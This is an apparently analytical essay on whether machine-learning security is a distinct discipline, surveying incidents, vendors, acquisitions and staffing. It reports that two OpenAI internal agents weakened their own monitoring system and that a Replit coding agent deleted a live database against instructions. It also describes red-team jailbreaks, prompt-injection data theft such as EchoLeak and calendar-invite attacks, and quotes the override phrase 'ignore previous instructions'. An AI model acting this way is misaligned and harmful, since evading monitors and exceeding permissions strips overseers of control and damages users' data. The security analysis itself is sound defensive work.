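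By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Simple methods often worked as well as attacks that use calculus to construct an input, and sometimes better. One model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions across an image. In another operation, testers discovered a product's internal functions by writing prompts in a language with little training data. They then injected an instruction that made the LLM write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

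These evaluations show what skilled testers can do with permission and time, which may differ from what criminals choose to do. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of real attacks, in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a machine-learning phishing detector. The attackers used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching company logos.

So Schneier seems to have been right that mathematical attacks would be rare outside research. But he mostly contrasted them with hacking the surrounding software, and some attacks require neither calculus nor a software flaw, such as stretching a logo or writing a persuasive email to the appliance company's support agent.

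### What practitioners have seen

In the best early survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever seen anyone circumvent their AI systems. Of the 24 who had, five described machine-learning attacks, six data breaches, and four other conventional attacks, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The remaining nine gave too little detail to classify.

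Two of the five reported machine-learning attacks may not have been attacks. They were recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the people who reported them were not sure that anyone had caused them deliberately. The clearest case was an unusual form of poisoning, in which a partner company's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Excluding the two car cases leaves three machine-learning attacks among the 24 reports, while including them and all nine vague answers gives 14. The survey therefore shows that these attacks happened, but gives only a poor idea of their share. It also predates ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about agents.

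*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by many of the same researchers, collects 32 incidents from published and new reports. They found that many of the incidents resulted from failure to follow established security and privacy practices. This favours Schneier's prediction, though 32 cases that happened to come to light are not a representative sample.

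Low numbers may also mean that attackers have had few chances. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners were not very worried about attacks because few outsiders had access to their models. That explanation doesn't apply to the support agent, which reads email from anyone. If more companies deploy such agents, older surveys will become a worse guide to how often attackers get the chance.

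### A registry of incidents with agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent collection. It contains 487 records of events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Harm counts as real in the registry only if a person or organisation suffered a consequence. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, does not qualify because nobody documented any harm to a customer.

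| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, misuse or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up nearly three-fifths of the records but only five of the 184 cases of real harm. Much of what people know about attacks on agents therefore concerns what attackers could do. That knowledge still matters because disclosed weaknesses can lead to real harm. In one of the five cases, a disclosed weakness had exposed a release token, which somebody used to publish an unauthorised version of a software package.

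The 92 harmful events in the first row include both attacks on AI systems and misuse, where someone uses an agent against a third party. The totals in this table also don't separate stolen passwords from injected instructions, so we can't use them to determine whether the fifth premise is true.

The registry's counts also cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents were running. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The largest single source is Johann Rehberger's blog, which also supplied ten of the eleven attacks that researchers mapped to classical principles. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could have influenced what they collected and how they classified it. However, their strict definition of harm makes the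 threat look smaller, which runs against their employer's commercial interest.

### Looser counts

Other lists are much less strict. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents uses AI-generated summaries of news reports. Its entry *PromptFix Attacks Expose Critical Vulnerabilities in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) classifies researchers' tests as an incident with realised harm. Another, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), reports on criminals who use AI agents to steal passwords and extort companies. These attacks use AI, but the victims may have no machine-learning systems. A third, *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), covers a report that 32% of organisations had suffered breaches involving programming interfaces, and describes no particular event.

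Security vendors have similar problems with definitions. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists break-ins alongside a case in which two of OpenAI's internal agents weakened the system that monitored them. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* started with 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents and confirmed only 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those 344, an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved.

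In the best-known failure of this kind, in July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. OWASP argues that an attacker could have used prompt injection to exploit the same permissions, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). This is a good reason to restrict an agent's permissions, but the deletion was an accident, so it is not evidence about which routes attackers use.

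Even academic definitions can be broad. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers vulnerabilities and red-team test results, and that a stricter one may be desirable.

### Sorting individual cases

Attacks can be classified more clearly by the weakness the attacker exploited, whether or not the attacker used AI. An attack is classical if it did not depend on a model's learned behaviour. If it did, the attack is mixed if an ordinary limit on access could have prevented the harm while leaving the system able to do its job, and ML-specific otherwise.

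Several prominent attacks on AI companies and their customers are classical under this rule. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many agent frameworks use to reach LLMs. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 an autonomous bot stole the project's publishing token through another company's compromised build system and released two versions with a backdoor. People downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in the three hours these versions were available. Attackers used stolen maintainer tokens to release another backdoored version in October, according to PointGuard AI, and probably obtained passwords and cloud credentials from the machines that ran it. The bot in the March attack was an AI system, but a person with the same token could have done the same damage.

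Similarly, the publisher of postmark-mcp, a package that connected agents to an email service, released fifteen harmless versions before adding a single line that leaked data. Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaked 1.5 million access tokens in 2026, including OpenAI keys in plain text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* lists the Moltbook leak among "prompt leaks", although it looks much more like an ordinary data exposure because it involved stored credentials.

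A research exercise at the consulting firm McKinsey closely resembles Schneier's swapped-labels example. An agent from the company CodeWall found an SQL injection flaw in McKinsey's AI platform and endpoints that required no login. DZone points out that when a company keeps its system prompts in the same database as its user data, an attack on the database can also reach the prompts. Someone who could edit them would control the LLM's instructions without having to trick it. McKinsey closed the open endpoints within 24 hours and said that nobody outside the exercise had gained unauthorised access to client data.

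The phishing pages and the sabotaged labels are ML-specific. So is the extraction of Bing Chat's system prompt in 2023, since the LLM had to read the prompt to follow it. EchoLeak is mixed because an injected instruction misled the LLM, but blocking the route by which data left Copilot would have prevented the theft without stopping Copilot from answering questions about email. The attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, which saved a malicious instruction in the assistant's memory, is mixed for much the same reason.

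| Case | What the attacker or tester exploited | Group | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM releases | Stolen publishing tokens | Classical | Real attacks |
| postmark-mcp | Users' trust in a package | Classical | Real attack |
| Moltbook | Exposed credentials | Classical | Real leak |
| McKinsey's AI platform | SQL injection and missing logins | Classical | Research exercise |
| Phishing pages | Errors in a learned detector | ML-specific | Real attacks |
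| Sabotaged labels | A model's reliance on training data | ML-specific | Real, from one survey reply |
| Bing Chat's prompt | An LLM's willingness to repeat its instructions | ML-specific | Real, with little harm |
| EchoLeak | An obedient LLM and a route out for data | Mixed | Demonstration |
| ChatGPT's memory | An obedient LLM, editable memory and a route out | Mixed | Demonstration |

These cases are only examples, so the number in each group says nothing about how common such attacks are.

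### How the mixed cases change the answer

Supporters of the extension view can count the mixed cases as classical, because a security engineer could have prevented the harm without improving the model. The ML-specific group then consists mainly of attacks on filters, classifiers and training data, plus some prompt extraction. Supporters of a separate discipline can reply that the attacker got in through the model and needed no stolen password or software flaw. If they are right, most well-known attacks on agents are evidence for the fifth premise.

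This choice changes the list of known weaknesses a lot but the record of actual damage much less, because both mixed cases in the table are demonstrations. The two are easy to confuse, as in Help Net Security's headline that prompt injection "drives most agentic AI security failures in production". The article's main support is that OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk, which is a count of the kinds of risk that involve the technique, not of the attacks that used it. The real attacks that the article describes in most detail spread through malicious packages.

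The classification also depends on the fourth premise, which concerns whether companies can contain a model and still get useful work from it. A refund agent can do its job within a $100 limit, so an injection that made it pay out $900 would be a mixed case. An agent that needs wide discretion may have no comparable limit. Without one, the same injection would be an ML-specific attack, and classical engineers could do less about it.

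There is some direct evidence that people are trying prompt injection outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Removing tutorials and news articles from the matches left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The sites' own operators had placed four out of five of these injections. Across this search and two smaller ones, the most widespread template told the model to return random numbers. Thousands of the injections were meant to protect a site's content or expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 were meant to manipulate what models said about someone's reputation.

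Khodayari and colleagues then tested 13 models on pages containing injections. The models complied in at most 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in about 1% or fewer when the page's structure was preserved. Most of these injections seem to be a nuisance to companies that collect web pages, and few look like attempts at theft. But searching public web pages for familiar phrases will miss injections that are worded differently or sent by email.

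Schneier now takes attacks through the model more seriously. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Schneier, Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks on LLM systems have developed into a distinct class of malware. They describe seven steps, which start with an injected instruction and include gaining more permissions, persisting into later sessions and spreading to other systems. A longer 2026 paper with the same title counts twelve incidents in 2024, of which five persisted and two completed five steps. At least some of these incidents were researchers' demonstrations, so these counts partly reflect what researchers have learned to do.

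Schneier's recommended defence is familiar, and it has changed less than his view of how attackers get in. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2026) summary, defenders should assume that the first step will succeed and limit the agent's privileges and permitted actions so that the later steps fail.

### Attacks that nobody records

Machine-learning attacks may be more common than these collections suggest. A company usually notices when someone encrypts its servers, but it may never notice that one in a thousand photographs submitted for refunds had altered pixels. Model extraction can look like a customer sending many queries. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that many attacks on AI go unreported or come to light only after deployment. It cites an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks, of which 53.6% targeted models, but because that dataset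 covers only attacks on AI, it can't show how common they are compared with ordinary break-ins.

Victims also have little reason to publish, and Grosse and colleagues found that released reports lacked crucial information about the company and its AI application, which made attackers' motives hard to study. Conventional break-ins go unreported too, but the law often requires companies to disclose stolen personal data and rarely requires them to disclose that someone fooled a classifier. The records therefore probably understate ML-specific attacks more than classical ones.

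The largest omission is probably spam, fraud and malware, where people have been evading learned filters since at least the early 2000s. One participant in Grosse and colleagues' survey described users who tried different comments to see what triggered the company's spam and abuse models, then shared what they learned. People don't file incident reports for individual spam messages that get through, and Kumar and colleagues' registry covers agents, so it leaves out most of this activity. If someone could count every attempt, ML-specific attacks might well outnumber all the others in this section.

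The fifth premise is therefore true as stated, since attackers use ML-specific attacks every day. But the best evidence for it comes from work that email providers, banks and antivirus companies have done for about two decades without needing a new discipline. The claim of novelty is stronger for agents, but the documented harm involving them so far comes more clearly from stolen tokens, malicious packages and accidents than from prompt injection.

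## Tools: whether the products form a lasting category of their own

If ML security is a new discipline, its products should form a separate market, with specialist vendors that stay independent and customers who budget for them separately. If it is an extension of classical security, the products should become features of tools that security teams already use. For example, code scanners would add model scanning, and gateways would add guardrails. Sales and takeovers are easier to check than most claims in this debate, but they may be weaker evidence about the discipline than either side would like.

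### What vendors sell

Zeltser and Yu maintain a catalogue of products that defend AI systems. In July 2026 it listed 239 products. The catalogue uses their AI Defense Matrix, which has 48 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of asset and six security functions.

A product qualifies only if it defends an AI system, rather than using AI to defend something else, and customers can already get it, at least as a public preview. Zeltser says the two use AI tools to check vendors' claims against public sources. This keeps out products that exist only in press releases and establishes what a product offers, but not how well it works.

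Zeltser and Yu then record every cell that a product covers, and call each entry a coverage claim. Suppose a guardrail blocks malicious emails before the support agent reads them and alerts staff to suspicious ones. It would have one claim for protecting runtime data (the prompts, documents and memories that a model works with) and one for detecting attacks on that data. The functions "protect", "detect" and "identify" have 312, 302 and 202 claims, and these three alone average more than three claims per product. Only 16 products cover just one cell. According to Zeltser, about a third of the claims concern a secondary capability of the product, so a vendor's list of capabilities is a poor guide to what its product was built to do.

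Almost half of the products fall in one cell, the protection of runtime data, while more than a quarter of the cells are empty. Only nine products help with responding to an attack on an AI asset, and only two with recovering from one. Zeltser and Yu searched specifically for more response and recovery products and mostly found announcements, or general recovery tools with an AI label.

Zeltser's explanation is that identifying, protecting and detecting depend largely on technology, whereas response and recovery depend more on people. Yu had noticed the same shift from technology to people in ordinary security products. A second reason may be that companies presumably already have the generic tools that the matrix by Zeltser and Yu relies on for response and recovery on model servers. The number of empty cells therefore doesn't show whether classical tools are good enough, which would favour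 the extension view, or whether nobody knows how to build the missing products, which might favour the view that machine-learning security is a new discipline.

The few recovery products are also a mix of classical and new techniques. Rubrik sells software that reverses an agent's actions, which is close to restoring a backup. Hirundo sells machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model and has no obvious classical counterpart.

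### Old vendors and new ones

Established vendors quickly began protecting the AI assets that resembled those they already defended. Application-security firms such as Snyk and Semgrep cover AI-generated code, data-security firms such as BigID and Cyera cover training data, and cloud-security firms such as Wiz and Tenable cover the platforms that models run on. New firms focused on four other assets: models, runtime data, agent identities, and the tools and settings that connect agents to other systems. Palo Alto Networks and the identity company Okta also compete there.

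This division doesn't match the technical evidence on where classical methods stop working very well. Poisoned training data is among the harder problems in ML security, but training data went to data-security firms on the grounds that it is still data. Agent identities attracted dozens of startups, yet Zeltser describes agents as a new kind of account holder within "the familiar discipline of identity management". Vendors seem to have followed their existing products and customers, which makes business sense but is a poor guide to what is technically new.

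### Who bought whom

Large vendors have since bought many of the new firms. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight such deals over 18 months in 2024 and 2025, worth more than $2 billion together. In 2026, SailPoint bought Entro for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*), and Cyera bought Oasis Security for $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Cyera buys Oasis Security for $1bn to police AI agents*). Most recently, in December, F5, which sells products that manage and protect application traffic, agreed to buy Zenity for about $700 million (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*).

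| Buyer | Firm bought | Price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million (estimate) | Testing of models |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | The basis for a new AI security product line |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detection of attacks on AI |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Guardrails for LLMs and agents |
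| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Defences around a running model |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Control of AI use across a company network |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Monitoring of generative AI use |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Risk management for AI systems |
| SailPoint | Entro | $200 million (reported) | Security for AI agents |
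| Cyera | Oasis Security | About $1 billion | Control of the accounts that agents use |
| F5 | Zenity | About $700 million | Monitoring and limits for agents |

Jonathan Care, an analyst interviewed in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), adds that Cisco bought Astrix in 2026 and 1Password bought Apono, again for agent and machine identities. Zeltser gave Lakera and Astrix as examples of firms founded to secure AI. Larger companies now own both, as well as more than one in ten of the products in the catalogue.

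F5's reasons for buying Zenity are relevant to the argument about containment. F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, wrote that "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action". In his example, an AI agent follows an instruction that an attacker hid in a calendar invitation, and it exposes files and passwords. Its permissions allow every step. Zenity's software learns what each agent is supposed to do and sets boundaries accordingly, while F5 can block requests as they pass through its equipment.

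The premise here is that classical limits aren't enough, and it comes from a company that is spending $700 million on the alternative. A classical engineer would ask why an agent that reads strangers' invitations could also reach the passwords, and might add that a learned model of normal behaviour is another defence that works only most of the time. Still, Anand's example is realistic for agents with wide discretion, since their owners may have had good reasons for granting each permission.

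Some buyers are not security companies. Anaconda, which runs a platform for AI development, bought Enkrypt AI, the publisher of the agent incident registry, as reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Anthropic agreed in October to buy Opaque Systems, which uses protections built into hardware to let companies run AI on sensitive data. If model makers include more security with their models, independent guardrails will lose some of their market, but perhaps not all of it. In Huxiu's *管住AI，成了一门新生意* (2026), an article on AI security as a business in China, the startup founder Liu Yan points out that a model maker's protections cover only its own models. A company that uses models from several makers would still need something else.

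Totals for these deals depend heavily on what counts as AI security. Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, calls Varonis an "AI security specialist" and reports that Proofpoint agreed to buy it for $6.3 billion, more than all the deals in the table combined. But the deal's stated aim is a platform that controls access to data and prevents its loss while companies adopt AI, and much of that is ordinary data security.

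### How much money is involved

Funding figures have the same problem. According to an analysis by Mike Privette that Zeltser cites, products that secure AI and security products that use AI together accounted for 9% of cybersecurity funding deals and 3% of the money over three years. The average AI deal was therefore about a third the size of the average cybersecurity deal, as one would expect if most of the firms were young. Privette reads the figures as a sign that established vendors are absorbing AI security, as they did cloud security.

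PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) gives a much higher share, with "AI-native" firms making up 50.5% of the world's venture capital deals in cybersecurity in 2025. Both analysts included AI used for security, so they almost certainly defined the category very differently to get 9% and 50.5%, although the periods also differ. Neither figure isolates ML security as defined here, so neither shows how much investors are putting into it.

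The investment bank Momentum Cyber disagrees with Privette about absorption. Its report *The Capital Markets of AI in Cybersecurity* (March 2026) counts more than $15 billion invested in AI security since 2022 and finds that acquisitions are still limited, with large independent leaders only now forming. The three biggest 2026 purchases in the table were all announced after the report came out. But some specialists are still growing on their own. Huxiu reports that HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September, and that its chief executive put its annual recurring revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, more than ten times that of a year earlier.

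For the size of the market, the most useful numbers come from Gartner (2026), a research firm. In August it forecast that companies would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. It names four segments:

| Segment | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million | $851 million |
| AI usage control | $433 million | $749 million |
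| AI governance platforms | $275 million | $462 million |
| AI gateways | $251 million | $429 million |
| Other | $1,368 million | $2,292 million |

"Other" is by far the largest row, with nearly half the spending, so the market has hardly settled into categories yet. The market is also small. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner expects companies to spend $247.5 billion on all information security in 2026. Spending on securing AI equals about 1.1% of that, and would equal about 1.7% in 2027.

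In May, Gartner (2026) forecast $51.3 billion of spending on "AI cybersecurity" in 2026, which is 18 times its figure for securing AI. The larger figure does not measure the market for protecting AI systems, though vendors may present it that way.

### Forecasts of what will last

Care, who works for the analyst firm KuppingerCole, expects several of today's categories to become features of other products. He told Zorz that model scanning, inventories of AI components and most posture management belong inside cloud-security platforms, data-security platforms or developers' tools. He said standalone detection of prompt injection is "on borrowed time", because gateways and model makers' own guardrails will absorb it. If he is right, some of the most common products in the catalogue would no longer be sold separately.

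Care expects the lasting category to be products that decide, while an agent is running, what it may do and on whose behalf. He compares it to fraud detection, a market he helped define at Gartner. At first, several departments dealt with fraud but none had a budget for it, and companies could buy only separate tools for recognising a customer's device, applying rules and analysing behaviour. A real market formed once buyers saw that they had to combine the signals from these tools and decide at the moment of each transaction.

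A product that decides whether each of an agent's actions may go ahead seems a lot like a reference monitor. If Care is right, the most durable ML security product could be an old mechanism sold as a new product. That would fit the separate-discipline view's prediction about vendors but support the extension view about methods. The comparison with fraud complicates this, because a fraud engine typically estimates how suspicious a payment is and is sometimes wrong. If agent products work like that, buyers will again rely on a measured success rate rather than an enforced rule.

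Gartner partly agrees with Care. It expects large vendors to keep their lead in gateways and governance platforms, which often build on systems that companies already have. Startups are entering application security and usage control in larger numbers, and Gartner expects bigger security companies to buy them. But it also says traditional tools need significant updates to handle threats specific to AI, and advises companies to combine these tools with ones made for AI security.

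The most optimistic forecast for independent vendors comes from Workbench, a startup investor. In *The defining AI security company*, it predicts that a new firm will do for AI security what Wiz did for cloud security, by arriving just as customers work out what they want. It argues that the first products focused on the model, whereas agents pose the greater risk. To show how fast the risks are changing, it counts roughly thirty CVEs related to MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, in the first sixty days of 2026. Workbench has an obvious interest in this prediction, and Wiz is an awkward example of an independent vendor because Google agreed to buy it in 2025.

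### From the market to the discipline

The extension view has so far been the better forecast. Large vendors are turning specialist products into features, and Forrester tells security chiefs that model scanning, prompt filtering and other AI protections are coming to the platforms they already use. But some of the reasons have nothing to do with how models fail. Forrester writes that the vendors buying startups wanted to save time, acquire talent and avoid being the only major vendor with nothing to say about AI security. The startups faced customers with tight budgets and governments with different rules about where suppliers must be based. Customers that already have dozens of security products may also prefer adding a feature to signing another contract, however unusual the technology is.

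One of those motives, acquiring "PhD-level experts", arguably supports the view that ML security is a new discipline. If established vendors needed to buy this expertise, they presumably didn't have enough of it, so ML security must involve some knowledge that an experienced security company can't easily produce in-house. That is evidence of a specialism, but not necessarily of a separate discipline, since companies also buy in expertise on payroll tax, which is still considered part of accountancy.

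Cloud security is still a field with its own specialists and budgets, even though established vendors bought many of its startups, so absorption is weak evidence about whether a field will last. Gartner (2025) identified two kinds of cloud-security product as the main drivers of growth in security software, the fastest-growing part of the security market. In March 2026, the 302 security chiefs surveyed by BCG, a consulting firm, expected their budgets for cloud security, among other areas, to grow. ML security could likewise have plenty of specialists even if few of its companies remain independent.

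Separate budgets are weak evidence too. Companies have paid for firewalls and antivirus software separately for decades, and nobody thinks that each needs its own discipline. Budgets also depend on who does the buying. Heyman (2026), in *Cross-Functional AI Risks Are Driving Security Purchase Decisions Well Beyond the CISO*, advises vendors that a committee of executives now shares these decisions with the head of security. Such a committee might create an AI security budget because several departments wanted a say. According to Huxiu, many companies in China have no AI security budget because they have barely started to use AI. They could add one as they use AI more, without any change in the theory of ML security.

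How companies use the products after buying them would be more informative than whether the products come from independent vendors or as firewall features. The extension view gains support if ordinary security teams can configure a guardrail, interpret its alerts and judge its failures after a little training, while a continuing need for outside experts would support the separate-discipline view.

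### Buying protection for the support agent

Suppose the appliance company has written its support agent but hasn't launched it, and has money for a few security tools. Two managers each list the tools they would buy. One thinks ML security is a separate discipline, and the other thinks it is an extension of classical security engineering. Other people with the same views might choose differently, but these lists are probably fairly typical.

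| Order | Separate-discipline view | Extension view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack tests by ML specialists on the agent and the damage classifier | No purchase: a $100 limit in the payment service and a login for customers |
| 2 | A standalone guardrail built for agents | An account for the agent in the company's existing identity system |
| 3 | A model scanner, and a tool that looks for poisoned support tickets | AI controls and logging in the existing gateway |
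| 4 | Software that watches the agent for unusual behaviour | Attack tests on the whole system |
| 5 | Agent identity and permission tools | A guardrail, if the gateway vendor offers one |

The lists contain many of the same items and differ mainly in their order and in whether the company signs contracts with specialists or adds features to products it has. Zeltser recommends first listing the cells that matter and checking which ones existing products cover, which is closer to the second manager's approach. Another team may already be running the right control.

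For the agent, the second order is better. The first manager could spend months choosing and tuning a guardrail while the agent was still able to empty the refund account. The second manager's first step needs only some programming, and it caps the loss from any email that gets through. David C recommends a rule of this kind, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While an LLM is processing information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A customer may ask for a refund but can't approve one, so the agent reading the email should only be able to file a request, which the payment service accepts or rejects.

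The first manager does better on the damage classifier. The second list doesn't address altered photographs until the tests in fourth place, and a gateway that checks text won't detect altered photographs. The classifier also has no permission that would be useful to remove. An early test by specialists would show how easily someone can pass off an intact kettle as broken. The company could then have an employee check a sample of the photographs, or all of those behind larger claims.

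Both managers will have to question vendors closely. For a guardrail, Zeltser suggests asking where it inspects traffic, which data leaves the company, and what happens to the application if the vendor's service goes down. The support agent might stop answering customers or carry on without protection, and the company should know which before it signs. For an identity product, he would ask how quickly the company can revoke a misbehaving agent's credentials, and what then happens to tasks the agent has already handed to others. The first manager, who relies more on startups, also needs to know what happens to the contract and the data if a larger company buys the vendor.

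Both should also remember the National Cyber Security Centre's warning about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. David C would look for vendors who understand how their products reduce it. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction.

A vendor can sell either manager software that enforces a refund limit, but someone at the company has to set the limit at $100 and decide what the agent should do about a customer whose kettle arrived broken twice. These decisions are harder for agents with broader jobs. Zeltser quotes Frank Wang, who writes about the security industry, as saying that the industry hasn't "fully figured out what guardrails we should be enforcing".

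The company will also do most of the response and recovery work itself. If staff discover that fraudsters have been filing false tickets for months, software can restore an older copy of the archive, but people have to decide which copy to trust and which refunds to challenge. Where the catalogue has no product for a job like this, Zeltser advises writing a procedure and putting a named person in charge of it.

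## Staffing: specialists, retrained security engineers or mixed teams

Whichever tools the appliance company buys, somebody has to set the agent's permissions, read its logs, test the damage classifier and respond when a fraudster gets through. The company could hire a separate ML security team, give its existing security staff extra training, or form a mixed team of security engineers and data scientists, who prepare data and build models.

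The separate-discipline view favours a dedicated team. If ML security has its own methods and standards of evidence, people probably need to practise it full time to become good at it. The extension view favours retraining, because much of the work is still deciding what a component may do and checking that it does no more, and existing staff already know the company's systems. The Five Eyes agencies' advice to handle AI security within established frameworks is consistent with retraining. Mixed teams suit intermediate positions. Sinha and colleagues want testers to attack the model and the surrounding software together, which is hard unless one team can do both. But supporters of either view could accept a mixed team for practical reasons, so a company's choice is weak evidence for either view.

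### What the work requires

The table divides the work on the support agent and the damage classifier into five tasks. It describes a typical person in each job, though some people know far more.

| Task | What a security engineer already has | What a data scientist already has | What neither usually has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Least privilege, accounts, enforceable limits | A sense of what information the model needs | A way to write policy for an agent whose task keeps changing |
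| Logging | Knowledge of which events to keep and how to protect the records | Records of model versions, inputs and scores | Knowledge of which patterns in those records suggest an attack |
| Model testing | The habit of thinking like an attacker, and tests of whole systems | Statistics, and the calculus behind training | Practice in adapting attacks to a model's defences |
| Data provenance (records of where data came from) | Access control, signed files, backups | An eye for odd labels and shifts in the data | A reliable way to spot tickets that are harmless singly but harmful together |
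| Incident response | Containing a breach, preserving evidence, revoking credentials | Retraining a model and comparing versions | A way to prove which training data caused a bad decision |

A security engineer can start on the permissions at once but needs help with logging from whoever built the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) described ML systems as "illegible" to security analysts. It recommended that developers work out which events would reveal an attack and send them to the monitoring system that analysts already use. For the damage classifier, developers might record every photograph's score so that an analyst could notice one customer submitting 200 nearly identical photographs of kettles.

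Model testing takes more mathematics. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, write an evasion attack as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq C(x)$$

Here *x* is the original photograph, δ is the change to it, and *C* is the label the classifier assigns. The attacker wants the smallest change that produces a different label. A data scientist will recognise the techniques for finding it from having trained models, but many security engineers won't.

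The data scientist may still solve the wrong problem. In an example from Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, a malware classifier converts each program into a list of numbers. A data scientist can fairly easily find a change to those numbers that makes malware look harmless, but an attacker can use the change only if somebody can build a program that has the new numbers and still works as malware. Judging which changes would leave the malware working is a security skill, so this task needs both kinds of knowledge.

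The last column mixes skills that specialists have with problems that nobody has solved. Specialists know how to adapt attacks to a defence, as Nasr and colleagues did for twelve defences. This is probably the best example of a useful skill that ML security specialists have and well-informed security engineers lack. But no specialist can reliably trace a false refund to particular training tickets or write a sound policy for an agent with an open-ended job, so hiring one won't fill those gaps. Few products help with response and recovery either.

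### Why companies did not defend their models, 2020 to 2023

Several older studies asked practitioners why they did so little about attacks on their models. Most companies did not yet have agents, so these studies are better evidence of how organisations behave than of current skills.

Siva Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who was sometimes the same person. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies and none were startups, so the sample was probably more security-conscious than most organisations. Even so, only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools.

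One analyst explained, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box." That may well have been a sensible priority at the time. More worryingly, many analysts wrongly assumed that popular ML libraries such as TensorFlow already protected models against attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts carried this assumption over from ordinary software, where they expected a large company to have tested its libraries thoroughly.

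Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) found in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* that developers also had misconceptions, often confusing ML security with threats and defences that had little to do with machine learning. They also found that developers thought about the security of whole workflows, whereas most academic researchers studied single models. The developers' approach was arguably better, since attacks on deployed systems often involve several components.

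In the survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, the number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had faced threats or expected to become a target. People who already knew about ML security also perceived the threats differently, so training might help, although people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn about the subject. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes another early study, in which Boenisch and colleagues questioned 72 practitioners and concluded that awareness was low because companies put functionality first.

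The most detailed explanation comes from Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 people who built models or gathered data for them, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork with an advertisement that didn't mention security. Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks on machine learning. Only one had put a defence in place, and nobody monitored a model for attacks.

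Some participants misjudged the threat. One worked for a company that let outsiders query its models over the internet, but thought an evasion attack would require access to the company's internal systems. Another, a manager who built models in banking, had never worked on a project with the security team but expected it to stop any attack first. Ordinary security controls do little to stop a customer from extracting training data through permitted queries.

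University courses had not helped much. Three participants had studied the subject in one, and each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Mink and colleagues warn that 21 freelancers may not represent the profession. Their interviews still suggest that awareness alone may not be enough, because participants also described short deadlines, defences that reduced accuracy, and having nobody responsible for protecting the model.

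### What employers reported in 2025 and 2026

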